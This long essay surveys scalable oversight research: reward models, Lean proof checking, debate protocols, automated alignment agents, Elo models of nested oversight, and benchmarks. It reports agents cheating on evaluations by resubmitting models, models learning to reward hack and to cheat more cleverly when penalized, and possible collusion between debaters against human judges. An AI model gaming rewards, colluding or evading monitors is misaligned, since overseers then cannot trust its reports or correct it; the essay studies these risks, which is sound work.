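A few careers and a convenient name cannot fully explain why the question survived if people with no connection to AI safety researchers also arrived at it. Bainbridge clearly did, since *Ironies of Automation* came out 33 years before the 2016 agenda. Among people who build AI, the best example is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which came from a Chinese company that a hedge fund finances and cites no work on scalable oversight.

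Shao and colleagues wanted a model that could write better mathematical proofs. Rewarding correct final answers wasn't enough, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and many proofs have no final answer to check. Experts could grade proofs, but only slowly. The team's solution had three main parts:

- Experts graded a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a verifier to predict their grades and list the errors.
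- The verifier could predict a low grade correctly while inventing the errors, so the team trained another model to check whether its criticisms were real.
- The team then trained a model to write proofs and grade its own work, using the verifier as the reward model.

Leaving aside a check on the format, the proof writer's reward was:

reward = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-grade) × (quality of its self-criticism)

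A model that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits the proof is worthless and correctly explains the errors, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. Taylor and colleagues discussed a similar reward for informative reports in 2016, but Shao and colleagues arrived at theirs while trying to improve a model's proofs.

The problem also recurred within a single project. As the proofs improved, the remaining errors became subtler and human grading took longer. The team responded by running the verifier many times on each proof and having a model check the errors it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human grading, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

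DeepSeek may not have read the oversight literature, but its work was not fully independent of it. Its method relies on a reward model, a technique from that literature that Christiano and colleagues had helped to make standard.

Other groups have looser connections to AI safety. Catalini and colleagues, who are economists, conclude that growth will be limited mainly by people's capacity to verify what machines do. But they also discuss AI alignment by name, so they had probably met some of the field's ideas. Gaube, Langer and colleagues, who wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), come from fields including psychology, computer science and law. They start from a European Union law that requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and from decades of research on automation in aviation and nuclear power, including Bainbridge's. They ask who is qualified to oversee a system and what should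 happen when effective oversight is impossible. Their framework deals mostly with roles, authority and working conditions, which debate and amplification largely leave out.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) report in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that AI ethics researchers study human supervision as part of accountability. They examined 6,442 conference papers on safety or ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, so shared authors are unlikely to explain much of the common interest. The two communities' interests overlap only partly, because accountability also concerns who should answer for harm.

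### Weighing the explanations

The independent cases are evidence against the idea that the underlying question persisted because of a handful of researchers or a flexible name. DeepSeek would have needed a way to grade proofs even if the 2016 agenda had never existed. The researchers' influence is easier to see in the methods the field pursued. Debate and amplification came from a small group, and Shao and colleagues developed a different method without them.

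The evidence doesn't show whether scalable oversight survived because AI systems became more capable or because it was profitable. DeepSeek's graders fell behind because its model improved, but the company was improving the model because it wanted a more capable product. To tell these explanations apart, we would need work that is hard to check and that nobody wants to sell. The theory of debate comes close. Much of its support has come from a government institute and now from a philanthropic grant, which suggests that commercial demand alone wouldn't have been enough. But Google DeepMind has also paid for some of this research, so commercial interest may still have played a part.

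Scalable oversight may also have kept its place partly because Amodei, Irving and Leike came to lead companies and research teams, or they may have stayed with it because the problem remained important. Both could be true, and the two explanations are hard to separate because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without them.

Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of the problem's persistence. It could survive the move to language models because it doesn't depend on one kind of system. Better models and commercial demand then made it urgent again around 2022, when the people who had worked on it since 2016 already had a name and methods to offer. Without those researchers, the problem would probably still appear on research agendas, but perhaps as "verification" or "human oversight".

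## How much of the problem has been solved?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mathematicians would need a very long time to referee them all by hand, but about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (October 2026).

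### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write proofs. A small core program checks each proof by confirming that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check does not depend on how persuasive the argument sounds, and it works the same way for a proof with 100,000 steps as for one with ten. If the writer has skipped a step and left a placeholder, Lean reports it.

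Checking formal proofs with a program removes most of what makes oversight difficult. Checking takes little effort, so mathematicians can check every proof instead of a sample. The program works without any understanding of the subject, and a dishonest author can't change the result through persuasion. An obfuscated argument would also fail, because a single bad step invalidates the proof however many good steps surround it.

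Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intend. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone enters this in Lean but leaves out "positive". Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a very short proof that this different statement is false.

Lean would reject a proof with a sign error in the middle, but a sign error in the statement might go unnoticed, so a person still has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits on one line, while Andrew Wiles's proof takes more than 100 pages. In modern research, however, the definitions can also be long, and it takes an expert to see that one is slightly wrong.

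About 400 of OpenAI's manuscripts came without proof code, so mathematicians have to read those arguments themselves. Three manuscripts were withdrawn in a day, which means there are at least three errors, but we can't tell from this how common errors are.

Formal checking also works for computer programs if someone can write down exactly what the program should do. Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a good transit system or a good novel. Scalable oversight research also deserves little credit for proof checkers, since the first ones date from the late 1960s.

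### Ten failures that have benchmarks

Some safety problems have no formal statement but do have benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to invent training methods that made the failure less common in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

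For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 the training had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

This works like PGR, with a perfect score in place of the strong ceiling. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If the shares are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4, and if any benchmark shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by excelling on one test and neglecting the others.

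The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For every failure, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark they had never been told about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20%.

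Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and human researchers, for two reasons. The researchers never got to test and revise their ideas, while the agents revised theirs constantly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, and agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. For problems that already have good benchmarks, people seem to be needed less for ideas than for choosing and testing the benchmarks.

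Chen and colleagues deliberately left out research that is hard to supervise, and they give scalable oversight as one of two examples. They argue that automating research is comparatively safe when a benchmark can measure whether a fix works. When people have to judge the results, they may judge poorly and miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* called the benchmarks "objective". The later version calls them "pre-specified", which is more accurate because language models grade some of them. In a final set of open-ended tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the answers.

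The size of a benchmark also limits how small a change it can detect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. But the test for following instructions had only 200 prompts, so the check would detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten looks like real damage that was too small for the check to detect.

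The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitoring system was built from language models, so the count excludes any cheating too subtle for them to recognize.

Another test came closer to the situation oversight researchers worry about, in which a weaker system has to improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on tests of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the two models were only two points apart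 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158).

### Research that has no score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) covers work that Chen and colleagues left out. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, such as judging whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. Training agents on human approval isn't enough for these tasks, because people can approve of work that is wrong. The paper warns that even if all the individual results are correct, researchers may combine them badly and conclude that a dangerous system is safe.

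The paper describes two ways forward. Developers could train agents on easier tasks that people can judge, and rely on the agents to do equally well on harder ones. Or they could use scalable oversight to produce better judgements, for instance by splitting a fuzzy task into parts that are easier to check. It is therefore hard to hand the oversight problem itself over to AI agents, because supervising their work on it would already require part of the solution. The weak-to-strong experiment that Anthropic announced in April avoided this difficulty only because the researchers had the correct answers and could calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR).

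### What companies use

Companies have nevertheless used models to judge other models' work for several years. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to train a chatbot to be harmless with no human labels for harmfulness. The method has two stages:

- The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
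- A model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as human choices do in RLHF.

In Constitutional AI, a model judges which answers are less harmful using 16 principles written by Bai and colleagues, while people still label answers for helpfulness. This saves much human labour, so it is a good partial answer to the 2016 problem of limited human oversight. It helps less when the overseer lacks skill, because it works only where the model can already tell which answer is better. If neither the people nor the model can see that a piece of advice is dangerous, a principle against dangerous advice won't help.

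In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the problem of skill by training a model to write criticisms of computer code for the people who rate it. The model is much like the assistants in recursive reward modelling. To get training examples with known answers, they paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one.

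"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested a model trained to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and training would have kept rewarding those errors if the model had not found them.

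The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. When OpenAI announced the work, it said it had begun to build similar critics into its process for collecting human ratings.

By 2026, models were also checking much of the leading companies' everyday work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that, as of August, Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. They also cite Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, as saying that automatic reviewers now check its engineers' code and people step in only for exceptions. A researcher at OpenAI wrote that the only real option was to have another copy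 of the model read what the first had produced, though people had still been reading the code one or two model generations earlier.

Even so, Bodkin and colleagues found no documented production use of any scalable oversight protocol. Irving appears to disagree. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on AI risk, he said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely on "some version of scalable oversight", combined with training that shapes a model's character and a lot of monitoring.

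The two statements are compatible because the term means something different in each. Irving means any arrangement in which models help to supervise themselves as they get stronger, which probably includes automatic code review. Bodkin and colleagues mean protocols from the research literature, such as debate. When one model reviews another's code, there is usually no opponent to challenge the reviewer and no theoretical reason to expect honest reviews to win. Companies have adopted the use of AI to supervise AI, but no one has documented them adopting the features that were supposed to make it trustworthy.

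Monitoring depends on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the people instead, through a comprehension audit. Independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the team behind it. The team must explain the design, the behaviour of the code and the main findings without help from AI. If it can't, work on that piece stops until it can, and repeated failures can block the whole unit from releasing anything.

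Auditors need to examine only a sample of the work, so the proposal addresses the shortage of time better than the shortage of skill. A team can explain its work fluently even if it has missed a subtle flaw. Bodkin and colleagues also don't expect anyone to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody in the industry fully understands.

### How success depends on the gap

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has a rating of O in a particular game and the stronger system has a rating of S, the overseer's chance of winning is:

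P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues model how a system's rating in an oversight game depends on its general rating, which comes from people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The game rating stays flat while the system is too weak to play sensibly, then rises in a straight line as its general rating increases, and levels off once it has nearly mastered the game. The lines can differ for the overseer and the system it oversees, so some games favour the overseer, while in others the overseer falls behind quickly.

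They estimated these lines for four games. They also studied nested oversight, a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. The table shows how often nested oversight would succeed when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
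| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A wargame | 9.4% |

All four rates fall further when the gap is wider.

A made-up example shows why a chain doesn't help more. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when the two sides have equal general ability, and every extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. The total gap is again 400 points. If every step in the chain has to succeed, the chances are:

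| Steps in the chain | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

Each step is more likely to succeed if it is smaller, but more steps then have to succeed. Two steps work best here. If the game gave the overseer no advantage, adding the second step would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%. Recursive reward modelling and the other methods that build one overseer on top of another involve the same trade-off.

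The pattern matters more than the exact percentages. A company could train models specially for oversight, and an overseer who watches a system for months may need to catch it only once. On the other hand, Irving says that current models can manage only a couple of rounds of adversarial argument before their accuracy collapses, whereas people can debate for hours. Success rates measured with such weak debaters may be a poor guide to debates between far stronger ones.

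### Can it be solved in time?

In August 2026, Irving spent 90 minutes debating these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and helped write its 2016 agenda. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that today's institutions, or any much like them, probably cannot align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that people may have very little time to learn from systems they can still check. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, point out that AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one to the strongest. They expect AI with human-level abilities in every area to lead quickly to systems that far surpass people. Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers would then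 have to rely on methods tested only on weaker, safer systems. Those methods would have to work the first time, because a serious failure might leave nobody able to try again.

*AGI Ruin* also raises two objections specific to oversight. The first, a familiar one, is that a system will learn its human raters' predictable errors. The second is that two very advanced systems might do better by cooperating than by exposing each other's lies to a human judge. The usual reply to the second is that debate is zero-sum, so neither debater can gain by helping the other. That is true of the scores developers give them in training, but a system might end up wanting something other than a high score.

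Irving accepts much of this. He expects an abrupt change when systems pass human level, and all the evidence companies have comes from before that change. He gives the example of Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind was developing in about 2022. Its developers trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did this fairly well. But when they then taught it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalize better. Irving agreed that they might, but didn't think anyone should count on it as much as the companies do. He added that a current Claude model had recently mistaken a question about a rental contract for a cyberattack.

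He also says that no current method of scalable oversight is certain to work at scale, even in a simplified mathematical model, and that the problem of obfuscated arguments still has no good solution.

Irving disputes that researchers have to wait for superintelligence to learn how oversight will fail. They can write down a mathematical model of a very capable system and try to prove that a protocol works or doesn't. They can also design small experiments that reproduce a particular obstacle. His best evidence is obfuscated arguments, a serious problem with superhuman debaters that researchers discovered through debates between people in 2019, when no language model could have taken part.

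But the same history also gives some support to Yudkowsky's side. Researchers have known about this obstacle for about seven years and have only partial answers to it, such as prover-estimator debate. Finding an obstacle early helps only if there is enough time to remove it, and it doesn't show how many others remain. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to make a debate-based argument that a system is safe. It lists open research problems and says that solving them could make the argument compelling.

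The good behaviour of today's models doesn't settle the disagreement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Irving makes the related point that the reassuring evidence comes from training models that are still worse than people in many ways. Overseers could often tell when these models had done something wrong. That is evidence that oversight works when people can judge the results, which neither side disputes.

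Irving is more hopeful than Yudkowsky on the evidence so far, and his argument is easier to test. If theory and small experiments can predict how oversight fails, researchers should be able to identify an obstacle, fix it, and see the fix work on much larger models. They have identified one obstacle, obfuscated arguments, but haven't yet fixed it or seen a fix work at that scale. Yudkowsky's prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, and he says that once they do, it may be too late to act on the result.

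They disagree less about what to do in the meantime. Bensinger and colleagues call for an aggressive policy response to avert catastrophe. Irving answered "Now" when asked for the right time to slow AI development, and added that agreement among fewer than ten people could probably bring it about. Christiano reached a similar view in a series of lectures that November. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026) in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet rely on any proposed fix.

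## Does a problem that lasts show that knowledge is accumulating?

A research problem can stay open for ten years because nobody is making progress on it, or because researchers are learning a great deal about something very hard, so its age alone isn't evidence that knowledge is accumulating. Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan, who drew most of their examples from the history of physics and chemistry, each proposed a different way to judge whether a science is progressing.

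### Kuhn: a new paradigm changes the list of problems

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, distinguishes normal science from revolutions. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm that supplies their methods, problems and standards for a solution. They choose problems they can probably solve with techniques close to the ones they already have, so their results accumulate. In a revolution, an incompatible paradigm replaces the old one, and some old problems may no longer count as scientific.

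A scientific revolution can discard a problem along with its solution, and a later revolution can bring the problem back. Chemists once explained why metals resemble each other by saying that all metals contained phlogiston, a substance that was also supposed to make things burn. Lavoisier's chemistry dropped phlogiston and offered no other explanation for the resemblance. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists stopped expecting a theory to explain such qualities. Quantum mechanics later allowed them to explain colour and other qualities again.

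Kuhn still thought science progresses. Researchers rarely accept a new paradigm unless it solves a recognized problem and promises to keep much of the old one's ability to solve problems. But no paradigm solves every problem, so people comparing two have to ask, "Which problems is it more significant to have solved?" Kuhn also warned that scientists tend to overlook what a revolution has lost, because they learn their field's history from the side that won.

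On this account, if a problem stays open while the paradigm changes, we should check whether it is still the same problem. Kuhn's example is the word "mass", which physicists kept after Einstein even though Newton's mass is always conserved and Einstein's can turn into energy. The meaning of "scalable oversight" changed less drastically. The term first referred to human supervisors' shortage of time, and later also covered their shortage of skill.

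AI safety may also have had no revolution in Kuhn's sense. Researchers moved reward models from game-playing agents to language models without having to reject what they had believed about the agents. The field may not have had a paradigm to replace, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. Kuhn's account applies best to mature fields with shared standards, and in a field without them, ten years without a solution would not be surprising.

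### Lakatos: does the programme predict anything new?

In the BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) judges whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its predicted path, for example, a follower of Newton keeps the law of gravity and looks for an unknown planet that could be pulling it off course.

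Every programme has facts it can't explain, so Lakatos didn't think failures alone discredit one. A progressive programme leads to correct predictions that nobody would otherwise have expected. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it came back on time decades later. In a degenerating programme, supporters only adjust their theories to fit facts they already know.

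Debate can be read as a programme of this kind. Its hard core is the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and its protective belt is the rules for the debaters. Researchers have repeatedly changed these rules after a failure. They added cross-examination when liars exploited ambiguity, and designed prover-estimator debate in response to obfuscated arguments.

If the change of rules had only repaired an old failure, Lakatos would probably have called the programme degenerating. But the latest version, prover-estimator debate, also yields a testable prediction that the number of training debates needed should grow roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. With five rounds, lowering ρ from 4 to 2 should cut the number from about 1,000 to about 30. If trained debaters behaved like this, and obfuscated arguments stopped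 working, the change of rules would have produced a confirmed prediction as well as a repair.

Lakatos would have concluded very little from ten years without a solution. He thought research programmes may take decades to become progressive, and that staying with a degenerating one and trying to improve it isn't dishonest, as long as the record of its failures is public.

When people can see a system's mistakes, it is fair to treat an oversight method as more like a machine, which engineers are supposed to keep repairing until it works, than a theory of nature. But researchers also want these methods to work on systems that nobody has built yet, where they will have to rely on predictions.

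### Laudan: how many problems has it solved?

In *The Philosophy of Progress* (Laudan, 1981), a reply to critics of the 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, Laudan argues that science can progress without keeping every earlier solution. Later theories only have to solve more of the important problems than earlier ones did. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, sets out the book's measure, which amounts to:

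effectiveness = solved empirical problems − anomalies − conceptual problems

Each problem counts in proportion to its importance. An empirical problem is a question about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall. A conceptual problem is a fault in a theory, such as a contradiction, serious vagueness or a conflict with another well-supported theory. Laudan uses "anomaly" in an unusual sense, to mean an empirical problem that a theory hasn't solved but a rival has. An anomaly counts more heavily the longer the theory fails to solve it.

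So scalable oversight could stay unsolved for ten years or fifty without counting against any method. If one method then solved it, it would become an anomaly for the others. Until then, any progress would have to come from researchers solving smaller problems along the way and removing faults from their methods.

But it isn't clear how to count the smaller problems. If scalable oversight is one problem, researchers haven't solved it. If cost and skill are separate problems, reward models partly solve the first. If each task counts separately, researchers have solved many, from simulated backflips to the grading of chat answers. Laudan admitted that the theory still needed clear rules for telling problems apart and weighing their importance, and called it a sketch of a model.

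Moser makes two further objections to Laudan's theory. The first is that even a narrow, makeshift fix counts as progress if it raises the score. The second is that the theory is circular, because Laudan defines rationality by progress, progress by adequate solutions, and adequate solutions by the current standards of rationality. This is a practical difficulty for AI safety researchers, who have no agreed standard for when oversight would count as solved.

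Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it is more useful. Laudan argues that in the sixteenth century it was reasonable to work on Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, although the evidence did not yet justify believing it. Similarly, quick progress on debate would be a good reason to research it further, but not to trust it to supervise a dangerous system.

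### What crossed from one kind of system to the next

All three philosophers would want to know what later researchers kept. The table shows, for each of seven results and proposals, whether later work on a different kind of system relies on it. A later idea that merely looks similar doesn't count.

| Result or proposal | Where it started | Later work | Did it cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward models | Simulated robots and Atari agents, 2017 | InstructGPT, a language model, 2022; DeepSeekMath-V2, a reasoning model, 2025 | Yes, into everyday practice |
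| The analogy between debate and proof systems | Theory and a test with an image classifier, 2018 | Doubly-efficient debate, 2023, and prover-estimator debate, 2025, meant for models that write arguments | Yes, as a premise |
| Obfuscated arguments | Debates between people, 2019 | Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Yes, as a known obstacle |
| Recursive reward modelling | A proposal for trained agents, 2018 | OpenAI's code critics, 2024, look similar | Unclear |
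| Performance gap recovered | Language models, 2023 | Anthropic's automated researchers, 2026, used it to score the training of language models | Not yet tested |
| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning benchmarks | A proposal for pole balancing and Atari, 2016 | No clear case | No |
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning for oversight | A proposal for trial-and-error agents, 2016 | No clear case | No |

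Learned reward models have the strongest claim to being accumulated knowledge. Large teams that had no part in the 2017 experiment, including the one at DeepSeek, now depend on them. But they mainly address the cost of human judgement, so they help more with the older question than with the newer one.

The analogy with proof systems and the work on obfuscated arguments passed the test in a much smaller literature. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2018 debate paper and both later papers in the table, so his continued use of these ideas is weaker evidence than adoption by unconnected researchers would be. Both ideas could carry over easily because they concern arguments and computing power, not the workings of a particular kind of model. The team that found obfuscated arguments did so without needing an AI debater.

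The two proposals that researchers dropped have partly returned under other names. *TraPO*, which trains language models using few known answers, comes very close to the semi-supervised problem of 2016 but doesn't use the series of tests that Amodei and colleagues proposed. Amplification also delegates parts of a task, but its assistants learn by imitation, so it doesn't need the hierarchical algorithms.

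This is a little like the return of the chemists' old questions, except that no one declared the 2016 proposals unscientific; researchers had moved to systems on which the tests were inconvenient. When people return to a question without knowing the earlier work on it, they may have to rediscover what that work found. For example, someone deciding how many answers to label could stop too early, for the same reason as the agents Krueger and colleagues studied.

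An idea can carry over from one research agenda to the next without being right. A field can build on a mistaken premise for years, and a good proposal can disappear because nobody had time to work on it.

### Scores that rise with general ability

Benchmarks offer a more direct way to measure progress, but only if they measure the right thing. Ren and colleagues examined this for a range of safety benchmarks in three steps:

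1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled the tests and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

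The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four models differ by one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

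Ren and colleagues tested two datasets that researchers often use in oversight experiments. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine, and QuALITY is the set of questions about stories from the 2022 sandwiching experiment. The table also includes two benchmarks from other areas.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
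|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS (recognizing everyday moral norms) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Comparing the oversight figures with this average makes them look a little more extreme than they are, because they are correlations with a combined score, and a test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test. Even so, GPQA and QuALITY clearly behave like capability tests. A company could train a larger model, see its scores on them go up, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and argue that many oversight methods developed on such datasets are really ways to get better answers.

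However, Ren and colleagues took their figures from models answering the questions alone. They didn't measure how much a method helps an overseer, which is what an oversight experiment is meant to find out. In the sandwiching experiment, the important result on QuALITY was the 28-point gain that people got from a model's help.

They make a similar point about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, can be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. Across different models, it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it mostly shows which model knows more. Similarly, QuALITY could be a fair way to compare two oversight methods if the model and judges stay the same, but could be misleading for comparing results from different years.

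Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a person using the model with some oversight method gets 75%. Three years later, a better model gets 85% alone, and the person gets 90% with the same method. The method now adds 5 points instead of 15, but it removes 33% of the model's errors, compared with 38% before, so by that measure it works almost as well. Someone who saw only the person's scores, 75% and 90%, would credit the method with an improvement that came from the model.

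Ren and colleagues also list arguments for and against working on scalable oversight, and consider both kinds unreliable without measurements. One argument for it is that people will, by definition, need it to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One argument against it is that other tools, such as lie detectors for AI or programs that search code for vulnerabilities, could do much of the same work. A correlation can't settle either argument, since a method could make models more capable and still be necessary for safety.

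*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post about the findings by several of the same researchers, reports that around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. It recommends working on safety problems that larger models won't solve. That is sensible advice, but better scores on QuALITY don't show that larger models will solve the oversight problem. In a reply to adamk and colleagues, the commenter nostalgebraist questioned the use of "slope" alongside correlation without a definition in the methods section. The reported correlations don't depend on that term.

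Later researchers have mostly built on the finding. *Frontier Lag* (2026) names it as the closest model for an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites it as a reason to stop testing models in isolation and measure what a person and a model can do together. Its concern is help with malicious tasks, but oversight experiments need the same kind of measurement.

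The most thorough follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently, which suggests that the people who wrote them meant different things by the concept. One popular test of bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, much as Ren and colleagues had reported for one version of that test.

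Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human graders or more than one turn of conversation. That excludes most experiments in which people supervise a model, so we can't tell from their results how well those experiments measure oversight.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that capability and safety improve only partly together in AI agents. Safety training reduced agents' vulnerability considerably more than an increase in general capability would predict. Progress on safety can therefore be distinct from progress on capability, at least for problems such as malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

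### Accumulation, stagnation or a receding target?

The theory of debate is the best evidence for steady accumulation, because researchers designed each new protocol in response to known failures of earlier ones. Someone starting work on debate today knows which simple versions fail and what they would have to prove about a better one.

The case for stagnation rests on what people can do with this knowledge. Irving doesn't consider any current method certain to work at scale, and there is still no documented use of debate in production. Knowledge could still be accumulating, because researchers can learn a lot about why a problem is hard without becoming able to solve it.

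A receding target could make real improvements look like stagnation. The Elo formula that Engels and colleagues use for oversight shows how. Suppose a system starts 200 points above its overseer, which gives the overseer a 24% chance of winning, and the system gains 100 points a year for five years. The overseer's chance then depends on how quickly better methods raise its own rating:

| Overseer's gain per year | Gap after five years | Overseer's chance of winning |
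|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 700 points | 2% |
| 80 points | 300 points | 15% |
| 100 points | 200 points | 24% |
| 120 points | 100 points | 36% |

In the second row, the methods have added 400 points, but the overseer still wins less often than at the start. Researchers would have to test old and new methods on the same system to detect the improvement. *DeepSeekMath-V2* gives a real example of oversight becoming harder, since people had more trouble finding errors in the model's proofs as the model improved.

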